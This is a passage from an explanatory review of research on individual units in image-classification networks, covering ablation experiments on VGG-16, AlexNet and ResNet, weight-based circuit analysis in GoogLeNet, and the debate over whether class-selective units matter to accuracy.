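The 17.4-point drop after removing four units is not directly comparable with the drops in AlexNet, because balanced accuracy normally runs from 50% to 100%. If the network still correctly answered "no" on nearly all other images, the share of ski resort images on which it answered "yes" would have fallen by twice as much, from about 63% to 28%. Removing 20 units would have reduced that share to about 7%. By this estimate, removing the four units harmed recognition of ski resorts less than removing the single waterfall unit harmed recognition of waterfalls in AlexNet.

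The 20 units that are almost indispensable for ski resorts also help the network recognise other classes. Ski resorts can account for at most 0.27 points of the overall loss of 0.7, so other classes must have lost accuracy too. Classes also have to share units if each of the 365 has 20 most important ones, because that makes 7,300 places for only 512 units. The average unit would then be among the 20 most important for about 14 classes.

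Keeping only the 20 most important units tests whether they are enough without the rest of the layer. With 96% of the units removed, the network could still separate ski resorts from other scenes with a balanced accuracy of 77.7%, although it could hardly classify anything else. But few of the other scenes contain snow or mountains, so most are easy to reject. The result does not show that 20 units are enough to tell a ski resort from a ski slope, another class in Places365.

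The ski resort is a typical case. When Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for every class, removing the 20 most important units for each class left an average balanced accuracy of 53.0%. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average. For ski resorts, removing some of the least important units improved accuracy.

Another experiment in the same study supports these findings without removing any units. The researchers altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, though the changes were too small for a person to notice. The changes lowered the peak activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units, and raised those of units for beds, people's heads and sofas. Across 1,000 altered images, the units whose activations changed most were those that the removal experiments had shown to be important to the original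 class or to the false one.

### What retraining can repair

All these experiments test a network without training it further. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues also looked at whether a damaged network can recover. They used VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, trained on ImageNet with batch normalization. They removed groups of units with similar weights, from 1% to 25% of a layer at a time, and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

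The damage differed between classes as well as between layers. A layer could matter much more for one class than for the average class, and some classes improved when units were removed. This agrees with the class-level results from AlexNet, but a group of similar units may match several concepts, so the experiment provides little evidence about any one concept.

The researchers then removed a quarter of the units in each of the two layers where damage was greatest and resumed training. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy was within one point of the original. They repeated the cycle until about 80% of a layer's units were gone, and the network still recovered to within four points. Ablation therefore identifies the units that a trained network uses, but other units can often replace them if training continues.

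Meyes and colleagues also removed single units and pairs from a much smaller network that classifies handwritten digits. It has no convolutional layers and only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of these units lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and accuracy on four of the ten digits fell by more than 80 points each. Removing another unit lowered overall accuracy by only 1.4 points. The small effect of removing single units on overall accuracy in AlexNet thus depends on having many units and many classes.

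In the digit network, removing some pairs of units together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For one pair, the network classified more than half the images of the digit 6 correctly after losing either unit but incorrectly after losing both. Tests of single units can miss these joint effects, so a small drop in class accuracy may understate a unit's importance.

### Newer networks and newer methods

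Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly remove groups of units or directions, so they test the idea behind the earlier results more than they repeat them. The closest match is *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026), which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50. For each image, the researchers estimated how much each unit raised or lowered the score of the class the network chose. They then trained a second network to find groups of units that tend to raise scores together, and picked the group most closely associated with each class.

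Removing 2% of the units, chosen from the two groups most closely associated with the class "black widow" (a spider), greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected units produced a network that could classify black widows and little else. VGG-16 showed the same pattern for ski resorts, but this network is deeper and its classes are objects.

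Melander and colleagues also found that removing groups of units chosen by their effect on the score did more damage to the intended class, with fewer removals, than removing groups chosen by activations alone. Ablation can also be used to make a network forget a class. *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025), for example, selects units for removal by how much more strongly they respond to the unwanted class than to the others. Ranking units by their effect on the score might achieve the same with fewer removals.

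The difference was even clearer in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and computes a long list of numbers for each one. Melander and colleagues treated each position in the list as a unit. In the deeper half of the network, removing the units whose activations best matched a class hurt other classes more than the class itself. Removing units chosen by their effect on the class's score hurt that class most, though less selectively than in ResNet-50. Each trial used only ten classes with ten images each, and the researchers caution that this definition of a unit may not suit transformers.

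Removing well-chosen groups of units can still greatly reduce a transformer's accuracy. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces connected sets of units that represent a concept across several layers. Removing these sets lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of randomly chosen units.

Other studies silence groups of units chosen by the category that activates them. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024), silencing face-selective units hurt recognition most where those units had been most active, with a correlation of −0.61 between activation and the change in accuracy. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a similar test in a model that handles images and other kinds of input, where suppressing the top 10% of face-selective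 units impaired face recognition in particular. Because both tests silenced groups, neither shows that any single face unit is important.

There is less evidence that suppressing a single direction has a large effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an aircraft classifier with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer. Suppressing one feature across the whole image lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average, and its probability by less than 0.001.

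That average covers eight selected features and measures changes in scores, whereas the AlexNet results concern the class that lost the most correct answers. A feature could have a small average effect and still matter for a few classes or images. *SALVE* (2025), which also uses sparse autoencoders, suppressed the dominant feature of each class to varying degrees and found that some classes lost accuracy at much weaker suppression than others. The differences remained when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from new random starting values, so they seem to come mainly from the image network.

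## How does a wheel unit form, and how does it count towards a vehicle class?

The weights below a wheel unit determine what it responds to, and the weights above it determine which class scores it raises or lowers. Ablation tests a unit's overall effect without examining either set of weights. Researchers have interpreted some of these weights directly, most fully in GoogLeNet.

### From wheels and windows to a car

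A late VGG-16 filter has 4,608 weights, which are easier to interpret as 512 grids of 3×3, one for each unit in the layer below. The nine weights in a grid give that unit's effect at nine neighbouring positions. Someone who knows what the lower unit responds to can often make sense of its grid.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, applied this idea to GoogLeNet, which they call InceptionV1. They call a set of units and the weights between them a "circuit". In one circuit, units for windows, car bodies and wheels feed a car unit. The car unit is number 447 in layer mixed4c, and they link it to units 237, 373 and 491 in the previous layer, mixed4b.

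In a 5 × 5 convolution, 25 weights connect each lower unit to each higher one. When the lower unit is active at a given position, it raises the higher unit's activation if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The car unit's weights are positive for windows at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the car unit's weights from the window unit are 0.5 in the top two rows, zero in the middle row and −0.5 in the bottom two. Its weights from the wheel unit have the opposite signs, and its bias is −4. In a photograph of a car, the window unit has an activation of 4 at three positions in the top rows, which adds 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 6. The wheel unit has an activation of 5 at two positions in the bottom rows, which adds 2 × 5 × 0.5 = 5. The car unit's activation is therefore 6 + 5 − 4 = 7. A bicycle with the same wheels but no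 windows gives 5 − 4 = 1. If the car is upside down, both contributions are negative and ReLU sets the result to zero. The car unit's activation therefore depends on where the windows and wheels are, as well as on how many there are.

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, checked the layout of a car unit's weights in another way. For each position in the grid, they generated an image that strongly activates the weighted combination of all the lower units. The images showed window-like shapes above wheel-like ones. This method doesn't require choosing three lower units in advance, but it can give a confusing image where one position responds to several different things.

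### How far the weights can be trusted

Many of the weights that Olah and colleagues present are not stored in the network in that form. To save computation, GoogLeNet often first combines the lower layer's maps into a much smaller number, using filters that cover a single position, and then applies the 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 filters to the result. To get one grid from the wheel unit to the car unit, the researchers multiply the two steps together:

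combined weight at position *d* = Σ *v*ₖ(*d*) *u*ₖ

where *u*ₖ is the weight from the wheel unit to intermediate unit *k*, and *v*ₖ(*d*) is the weight from unit *k* to the car unit at position *d*. The calculation leaves out the ReLU between the two steps.

Multiplying the weights between layers can hide a connection. Suppose the wheel unit has a weight of 2 to one intermediate unit and −2 to another, and both have a weight of 1 to the car unit. The combined weight is 2 − 2 = 0. But if the wheel unit has an activation of 1 and nothing else is active, the first intermediate unit outputs 2 and ReLU keeps the second at zero, so the car unit's input rises by 2. Voss and colleagues describe this happening in a unit that responds to object boundaries. Some of its inputs respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and others to fine detail on the opposite side, so strong influences from two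 layers below almost cancel out when the weights are multiplied.

The three part units are also only a few of the car unit's inputs. Researchers usually examine the largest weights, and Voss and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much the many small ones matter. A better test is to change a circuit and see whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, by Olah, reports that removing a unit for right-facing animal heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. *Zoom In* reports no such test of the car circuit, so its evidence describes some large weights well but is weaker as a full account of when the car unit is active.

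The same kind of analysis suggests that a wheel unit might form from units for curves and circles. In mixed3b, an earlier layer, Olah and colleagues found units for curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each for a different orientation. Units in later layers combine these curves into circles. Circle units would be natural inputs for a wheel unit, but the published car circuit starts at the wheel unit and doesn't trace its inputs. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), mixed4c contains many wheel units, so the one that feeds the car unit is not the network's only source of information about wheels.

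Parts seem to come before whole objects for animals too. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) traces features from layer mixed4b to mixed4e, starting with animal parts in specific positions, then parts in general, then specific animals. These features are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, so the result is stronger evidence for the order in which concepts appear than for each concept having its own unit.

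The path from the car unit to a class score is harder to follow because the next layer spreads the car response over units that respond mainly to dogs. The network's last step is much easier to interpret.

### From units to a class score

ResNet-18 has the simplest last step of the networks in this literature. It averages each of its 512 final maps into one number and calculates the score for class *c* as

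score(*c*) = *b*(*c*) + Σ *w*(*c*, *u*) *m*(*u*)

where *b*(*c*) is the bias of the class, *m*(*u*) is the mean activation of unit *u* over the image, and *w*(*c*, *u*) is the weight of that unit for that class. (In a ResNet, the final map includes values carried over from the previous block, so "unit" here means the whole map and not only the last filter's contribution.) ReLU has removed all negative values, so a unit with a positive weight can only raise a class's score, and a unit with a negative weight can only lower it.

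The table shows a network with three units and four classes. All the numbers are invented. For the photograph of a distant school bus, the wheel unit has a mean activation of 0.6, a unit that responds to yellow panels has 0.2, and a unit that responds to bicycle frames has zero.

| Class | Bias | Wheel weight | Yellow panel weight | Bicycle frame weight | Score | Score without wheel unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
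| School bus | 0 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Ambulance | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Mountain bike | 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Tabby cat | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The wheel unit adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the score of every vehicle class and subtracts 0.6 from the cat's. The yellow panels separate the bus from the ambulance, since the wheel unit raises both scores by the same amount. Without the wheel unit, the bus still scores higher than the other vehicles but lower than the cat, and the bus's probability after softmax falls from 47% to 29%.

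In a close-up of the bus, with mean activations of 1.0 for wheels and 1.5 for yellow panels, the school bus class scores 6.5 and the cat class scores 0. Removing the wheel unit changes these scores to 4.5 and 1, so the network still classifies the photograph correctly. The network therefore needs the wheel unit to recognise the bus in one photograph but not in the other, even though the unit's weights are the same. How much a class's accuracy drops when a unit is removed depends both on the unit's weights and on how many of the class's photographs have top two scores that are close.

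For a unit in this last layer, the formula gives the effect of removal exactly. The lead of class *c* over class *c*′ shrinks by

(*w*(*c*, *u*) − *w*(*c*′, *u*)) × *m*(*u*)

Even with a large weight, a wheel unit affects which class the network chooses only if the unit is active on the image and its weight differs between the classes competing for that image.

The calculation is more complicated in AlexNet and VGG-16. Their first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, so a wheel on the left of the photograph can count differently from one on the right. There are also two further ReLU steps before the class scores, so the wheel unit's effect also depends on which other units are active.

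Because ResNet-18 averages each unit's activations, a unit's label can also leave out much of what the unit contributes to a class score. Network dissection labels a unit using only its strongest 0.5% or 1% of activations, whereas the class score depends on all of them. Suppose a unit's activation averages 10 over the top 1% of positions and 0.5 over the other 99%. The top positions contribute 0.1 to its overall mean and the rest contribute 0.495, so about five sixths of the unit's average contribution comes from responses that its label doesn't describe.

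### Why class labels can produce units for parts

The class-score formula also helps to explain why training can produce a wheel unit without a label for wheels. The usual measure of error in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the last layer of ResNet-18, calculus gives the direction in which a change in a unit's mean activation would reduce this error:

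push on unit *u* = *w*(correct class, *u*) − Σ *p*(*c*) *w*(*c*, *u*)

The sum runs over all classes, and *p*(*c*) is the probability the network currently gives to class *c*. A positive push means a higher activation would have helped on this image. Training then adjusts the filters below in the direction that would raise the activation.

For the distant bus in the example, the push on the wheel unit is 0.34. The three vehicle classes have the same wheel weight, so the push comes entirely from the 11% probability that the network wrongly gives to the cat class. On a photograph of a cat, the push is negative whenever the network gives any probability to a vehicle. Over many images, training therefore changes the filter to respond more to what vehicles have in common and less to what appears in pictures of cats. Wheels are one feature that vehicles share and cats lack, so the filter can learn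 to respond to them without anyone marking where they are in the images.

The push on the yellow panel unit for the same photograph is 2.0, because most of the probability that the network doesn't assign to the bus goes to other vehicles. Training on the same labels can therefore produce both units that separate groups of classes and units that separate classes within a group. Each concept won't necessarily get its own unit, since several units together could provide the same information.

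An airplane unit in VGG-16 is a clearer example than the wheel unit of a unit that forms without a label for its concept, because ImageNet has the class "car wheel" but Places365, on which this VGG-16 was trained, has no class "airplane". Places365 has five aviation classes: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Some photographs in these classes contain no airplane. Even so, Bau and colleagues found that unit 150 of conv5_3 responds to airplanes accurately enough to pick them out in ImageNet photographs too.

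An airplane in an image is evidence for all five classes and against hundreds of others, such as kitchens and forests. A unit that responds to airplanes therefore reduces errors on all five, while other units can separate a hangar from a runway. This is probably why unit 150 formed, but Bau and colleagues studied the trained network and did not report how the unit changed during training. The explanation agrees with the earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues that the scene network had more units for objects that help distinguish scenes.

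Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes match concepts better, with higher IoUs, than units important to one class or none. We would expect this if a network is more likely to form a unit for a part that several classes share. But concepts that occur in many scenes may also cover more pixels, so the area limit on IoU could explain some of the relationship.

*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) compared filters with marked parts of objects. The parts that filters covered well were large, such as heads and torsos, or useful for recognising the object, such as wheels on vehicles and wings on birds. Filters covered headlights, eyes and tails poorly. Even the better filters responded to other things, so the study calls them weak detectors.

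Training doesn't always select a useful part. *Learning a Discriminative Filter Bank within a CNN for Fine-grained Recognition* (2016) describes filters meant to respond to image patches that distinguish similar classes, such as car models. In one failure, a filter responded to licence plates, which are common to many cars.

Such units also form in networks trained without class labels. Bau and colleagues examined generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images from random numbers. They found 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts in one layer of a GAN trained on pictures of kitchens. In another GAN, trained on pictures of churches, removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area of trees in the output by 53.3%. Units for objects and parts can therefore form because they help a network produce images, as well as because they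 help it distinguish classes.

### How an attack changes the units behind a class

The class-score formula suggests that someone could make a network give a wrong answer, without removing anything from it, by lowering the activations of units that support the right class and raising those of units that support the wrong one. The changes in VGG-16's units when it classified the altered ski resort photograph as a bedroom fit this pattern.

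Bau and colleagues altered the photograph with the C&W method, which searches for a very small change to the pixels that makes the network choose a particular wrong class. The bed, head and sofa units became more active in parts of the photograph that contained no beds, heads or sofas. So the false bedroom score came with false signals from the units that normally support the bedroom class, not just changes in the final layers.

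In the test on 1,000 images with various wrong classes, the units that changed most were those the removal experiments had ranked as important. This supports the rankings, because the attack changed the pixels without using the rankings to choose its targets.

The agreement is partly expected, since a method that searches for an efficient way to change a class score will tend to change the units that affect it most. The result is also about the change in each unit separately, so small changes in hundreds of less important units could add up to a large share of the effect on the score.

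The attack supports the claim that the network relies on these units, but it also shows that their names can mislead. A "bed unit" that becomes active on an altered photograph of a ski slope is responding to a pattern that no person would call a bed, yet its activity still counts towards the bedroom class. The name may still describe the unit well on ordinary photographs.

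## Do networks depend on their most selective units?

The waterfall, bed and ski resort units each match a concept and help the network recognise a class, but a few examples do not show that units matching a concept are usually important for recognition. A network could have many units that each respond to only one thing and still get most of its accuracy from units that match no concept people can name. Researchers have argued about this since 2018. Most of them have measured selectivity for classes, because the class selectivity index needs only class labels, not images with concepts marked in them. Their results therefore do not directly apply to units selective for concepts such as wheels.

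### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues asked why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training images. They reasoned that a network that memorises has more to store, so it should use more of its units and lose more accuracy when some are removed. To test this, they shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data, so that networks could learn the shuffled labels only by memorising them. They then removed units from the trained networks in random order, a few more each time. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct ones.

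The same pattern appeared in networks trained on correctly labelled images. Among 200 networks of one design trained on the same images, the five most accurate on new images withstood the loss of units better than the five least accurate. Across 192 networks with different training settings, robustness to losing units correlated strongly with accuracy on new images (0.914).

If good networks depend little on any one unit, highly selective units may not be especially important to them. The researchers tested this in a fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes such as automobile, truck and frog), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They calculated each unit's class selectivity index, set its output to zero, and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. They chose zero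 because fixing units at their average activation did more damage.

The researchers compared each unit's selectivity with the damage caused by removing it, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did almost no damage. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. When each layer was analysed separately, most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship between selectivity and damage.

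Morcos and colleagues concluded that class-selective units may even harm a network, and that explaining networks through such units may be misleading. They left open whether this applies to units for parts or materials.

Averaging over classes explains part of the result, but it explains the ImageNet result better than those on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, as on Places365, a unit that serves one class can hardly change overall accuracy. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes each, so losing a whole class lowers overall accuracy by 10 points, and the effect of removing a unit that was indispensable to one class would be easy to see.

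### Selective units and single classes

Zhou and colleagues replied in the same year with the ablation study that included the waterfall and bed units. For every unit in an AlexNet trained on Places365, they compared two kinds of damage, the overall accuracy drop and the largest class accuracy drop, with four properties:

- the unit's highest class selectivity for any class
- its highest correlation with the probability that the network gives to any class
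- its highest IoU with any concept
- its L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of its weights, ignoring their signs

The study records a drop in accuracy as a negative number, so a loss of 23 points is −23. A positive correlation between selectivity and "accuracy drop" therefore means that accuracy falls less when a more selective unit is removed.

Removing units with higher class selectivity, class correlation or IoU tended to reduce overall accuracy less. Morcos and colleagues had also found that removing more selective units did less damage. But units that scored higher on any of the four properties tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for the class that suffered most. This relationship was strongest for class selectivity and class correlation, and weaker for IoU. Chance losses inflate the largest class drop for every unit, but there is no obvious reason they would make it rise with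 selectivity.

The two studies are therefore compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say. A unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to how much it contributes to overall accuracy, but a better guide to how much some class depends on it.

However, removing a unit does not always do the most damage to the class it responds to most. Zhou and colleagues tested how well a unit's properties predict the most damaged class. They trained five AlexNets from different random starting weights, fitted a simple classifier to the conv5 units of three of them, and tested it on those of the other two. The classifier correctly predicted the most damaged class for 38.08% of units from their selectivity for every class, 38.28% from their correlations with class probabilities, and 38.67% from their IoUs with 1,198 concepts. Averaging the three predictions gave 39.06%.

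Two AlexNets have 512 conv5 units in total, so these percentages correspond to 195, 196, 198 and 200 correct predictions. The differences are too small to rank the properties. All four results are far above the 0.27% expected from picking one of 365 classes at random, though always naming the most frequently damaged class would be a fairer baseline. The predictions were wrong for about 60% of units, but no method could get them all right, because when all the losses are small, which class has the largest loss is partly due to chance.

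Concept scores, which measure how well a unit matches objects, parts and materials, predicted the class about as well as class scores, which measure how it responds to each class. However, some of the 1,198 concepts are scenes, so the concept scores also contain some information about classes.

The L1 norm of a unit's weights was the only property associated with more damage on both measures. In the networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, it was unrelated to selectivity on ImageNet and negatively related to it on CIFAR-10. Some units therefore matter more than others, and the size of their weights gives some indication of which.

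The size of a single weight is a less dependable sign of importance than a unit's L1 norm. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights instead of whole units. Of the 10% of weights that affected accuracy most, at most about 25% were also among the largest 10%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. This is consistent with the result for units, because a unit's L1 norm adds up the absolute values of hundreds or thousands of weights.

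### Two training methods that reduce selectivity

Batch normalization rescales activations during training. Morcos and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with it withstood the removal of units better and had units that were much less class-selective. This fits well with Zhou and colleagues' finding that batch normalization reduces the largest drops in class accuracy.

Units in these CIFAR-10 networks had higher mutual information with the class than units in networks trained without batch normalization. Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, so a unit that responds to several classes, as a wheel unit does, can still score well. Batch normalization seems to favour such units over units selective for a single class.

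Dropout switches off a random share of units during training. A network can withstand this by keeping a few copies of the same information, but it needs only enough copies to survive the share switched off in training. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels lost little accuracy until the share of missing units exceeded the share used in training, and then lost it quickly. So dropout did not stop them from relying heavily on the units that remained.

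This is consistent with the much smaller drops in class accuracy that Zhou and colleagues saw after adding dropout to conv5. They switched off half the units during training but removed only one at a time in the test, far fewer than it would take for such a network to begin to fail.

### Comparing units within a layer

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found another reason why selective units can seem unimportant. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They recorded only whether each unit was active or inactive on an image, and defined its selectivity as

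selectivity = max over classes *y* of Σ *P*(*t* | *y*) log₂ [*P*(*t* | *y*) / *P*(*t*)]

where *t* is either "active" or "inactive", *P*(*t*) is how often that state occurs over all images, and *P*(*t* | *y*) is how often it occurs on images of class *y*. The sum is large if the unit behaves very differently on one class than on images in general.

In an idealised example with ten equally common classes, this measure and mutual information rank two units in opposite orders. A unit active on every automobile and nothing else has a selectivity of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and a mutual information of 0.47 bits. A wheel unit active on every automobile and truck, and nothing else, has a lower selectivity, 2.32 bits, but a higher mutual information, 0.72 bits.

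The researchers ranked the units by selectivity or by mutual information, then removed them cumulatively, starting from either end. They preferred this to removing single units because other units often carry similar information. When they ranked all the units of a network together, neither measure was a good guide to which units mattered. When they ranked each layer separately, in networks with ReLU, units with more selectivity or more mutual information mattered more.

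The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing each one alone lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points respectively. Two units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit lowers accuracy more, but across all four units, higher selectivity tends to go with a smaller drop in accuracy.

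Both conditions for the paradox hold in the networks of Morcos and colleagues, where selectivity rises with depth and removing a unit from an early layer does more damage than removing one from a late layer. The paradox may therefore explain part of the −0.428 on CIFAR-10, but it cannot explain all of it, because Morcos and colleagues also found a negative relationship within the early layers, though none within the later ones. They removed one unit at a time from convolutional networks, whereas Amjad and colleagues removed many units from networks without convolutional layers. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

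Morcos and colleagues had also repeated their tests with mutual information, which counts information about several classes, and found much the same results as with selectivity. It did not predict overall damage either, at least when they removed units one at a time. This weakens one possible defence of wheel units, that they score low on the class selectivity index only because they serve several classes.

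### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation can show what happens when a network loses a unit that was present throughout training, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* by changing the training objective.

For each batch of training images, they calculated the class selectivity index of every unit from its mean activation on each class. They averaged the index over the units of each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers would not dominate. Finally, they added the result to the usual measure of error:

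loss = error − *α* × mean selectivity

The error is the usual negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The researchers set *α* in advance. A negative *α* penalises selectivity, a positive *α* rewards it, and *α* = 0 leaves training unchanged. They did not apply this to the output layer, since its outputs have to be selective for classes.

With *α* = −1, for example, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. Reducing the selectivity to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13, so training will favour that change as long as the error rises by less than 0.13. A rise of 0.13 corresponds to the typical probability of the correct class falling by about 12%. The penalty therefore allows some drop in accuracy in exchange for less selectivity.

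Accuracy went up instead in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. The researchers repeated each setting with 20 different random starts.

| *α* | Mean class selectivity | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from *α* = 0 |

Accuracy fell below the ordinary level only when the penalty had pushed mean selectivity under about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy significantly even at the smallest positive *α* tested, and at *α* = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. Units that had stopped responding did not explain this loss.

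In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, mean selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percentage points. Reducing selectivity did not improve the network's accuracy. In a network similar to VGG-16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, and a tenfold reduction lowered it by about one.

These are averages over all units and layers. With a mean of 0.22, some units could still be highly selective, so the Tiny ImageNet result does not show that the network did better without such units. With the near-zero averages on CIFAR-10, far fewer units could be highly selective, and there the network performed slightly worse.

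### Could selectivity have moved to combinations of units?

Training could make single units less selective by spreading their responses over several units. Each unit would then look unselective, but some direction in the layer would still pick out the class. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

The first check used canonical correlation analysis, which compares the activations of two layers regardless of how the information is divided among units. If the penalty had only moved selectivity into combinations of units, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary network as closely as it resembles another penalised one. Penalised networks resembled ordinary networks less than they resembled each other at every setting except the weakest penalty on Tiny ImageNet.

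In the second check, the researchers searched each layer for the set of directions with the highest class selectivity. The highest selectivity they found, averaged over layers, fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity had fallen in combinations of units as well as in single units.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same whatever the penalty, even though single units had become less selective. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output may limit what the penalty can do. This matters for the waterfall, bed and ski resort units, which all come from last convolutional layers. The experiments show that a network can work with less class selectivity in single units near the output, but not that it can work without class-selective directions there.

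The index can also fall without any loss of information, so a low index does not prove that a unit has stopped distinguishing classes. Suppose a unit averages 3.0 on waterfall images and 0.5 on others, for an index of 0.71. If training adds 1.25 to its activation on every image, the averages become 4.25 and 1.75 and the index drops to 0.42. The difference between the classes is still 2.5, and the next layer can subtract the constant through its bias. Both checks allow for added constants, so such shifts cannot be the whole explanation in the earlier layers.

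Whether selectivity is "harmful", the word used in the paper's title, also depends on what one wants from the network. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) reports that Leavitt and Morcos later found less selective networks to be more robust to natural changes to images, and more selective ones to adversarial attacks, such as the one on the ski resort photograph.

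### Selective units early in training

If networks can do without class-selective units, it is odd that ordinary training produces them. Ranadive and colleagues tracked the class selectivity index in ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, where an epoch is one pass through all the training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four groups of layers that follow the network's opening layers. It fell again within a few epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

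They then removed units from networks saved at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third groups, this did more damage early in training than later, but the trend was less clear in the second group. Even early on, removing the most selective units from these groups did less damage than removing units at random.

In the last group, however, removing the most selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. Morcos and colleagues had found no such relationship in the later layers of their ResNet-50, but they removed one unit at a time. Removing many together also removes units that could have compensated for one another's loss, which may be why the effect appears only in the later study. Most of the named units in the case studies come from the end of the network, so this result is more relevant to them than the results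 for early and middle layers.

To find out whether the early rise in selectivity serves a purpose, the researchers applied a very strong penalty, *α* = −20, to the first three groups. Networks penalised from the start of training were clearly less accurate. Those penalised from the end of the first epoch or from the fifth epoch did almost as well as ordinary networks. Rewarding selectivity early on did not help.

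The researchers call the early selective units essential to successful training, but this seems too strong. When they lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, the networks recovered, although this took more than 20 further epochs. A mild penalty of *α* = −1 made little difference even when applied from the start, in line with Leavitt and Morcos's results. Avoiding a severe reduction in selectivity at the beginning seems to be what matters, and the damage from such a reduction is reversible.

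Ranadive and colleagues found that the early and late layers of a network carry very similar information during the first epochs. They suggest that early selective units offer a shortcut: the late layers could pass on rough class distinctions from the early layers before learning anything more complex. This is still a hypothesis, and they leave open how the early units help later learning.

### From classes to wheels

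The experiments so far measured selectivity for classes, and a wheel unit's score on that measure depends on the dataset. Suppose a wheel unit averages 3.0 on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks and 0.5 on the other eight classes. Its class selectivity index is 0.59, compared with 0.71 for a unit that averages 3.0 on automobiles and 0.5 on the other nine classes. On ImageNet, the indices would be closer, at 0.66 and 0.71, because the wheel unit's 50 vehicle classes are a small part of the total. A penalty on class selectivity therefore also acts on wheel units, so the results above have some relevance to them.

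But a unit can match wheels closely and still have a low index. Suppose a faint response everywhere gives a unit an average activation of 1.0 on every image, and wheels add 0.5 on the 50 vehicle classes. Its index on ImageNet would be only 0.19. If its strongest activations all fall on wheels, network dissection can still label it a wheel unit, because the method ignores the faint response. So a network with low class selectivity may have as many wheel units as an ordinary one. Running network dissection on the networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained would test this directly.

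Amjad and colleagues cite work by Jumpei Ukita (2018) on filters selective for a simple feature, edges at a particular angle. Removing these filters from early layers hurt accuracy more than removing unselective ones, while removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect. Selectivity for a feature can therefore be associated with importance to the network, even in layers where selectivity for a class is not. An edge is much simpler than a wheel, though, and wheel units appear in later layers.

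The best evidence for objects and parts comes from Bau and colleagues, who found that the VGG-16 units important to many classes match concepts best. They counted a unit as important to a class if it was among the four whose removal hurt recognition of that class most. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average unit is important to just under three classes.

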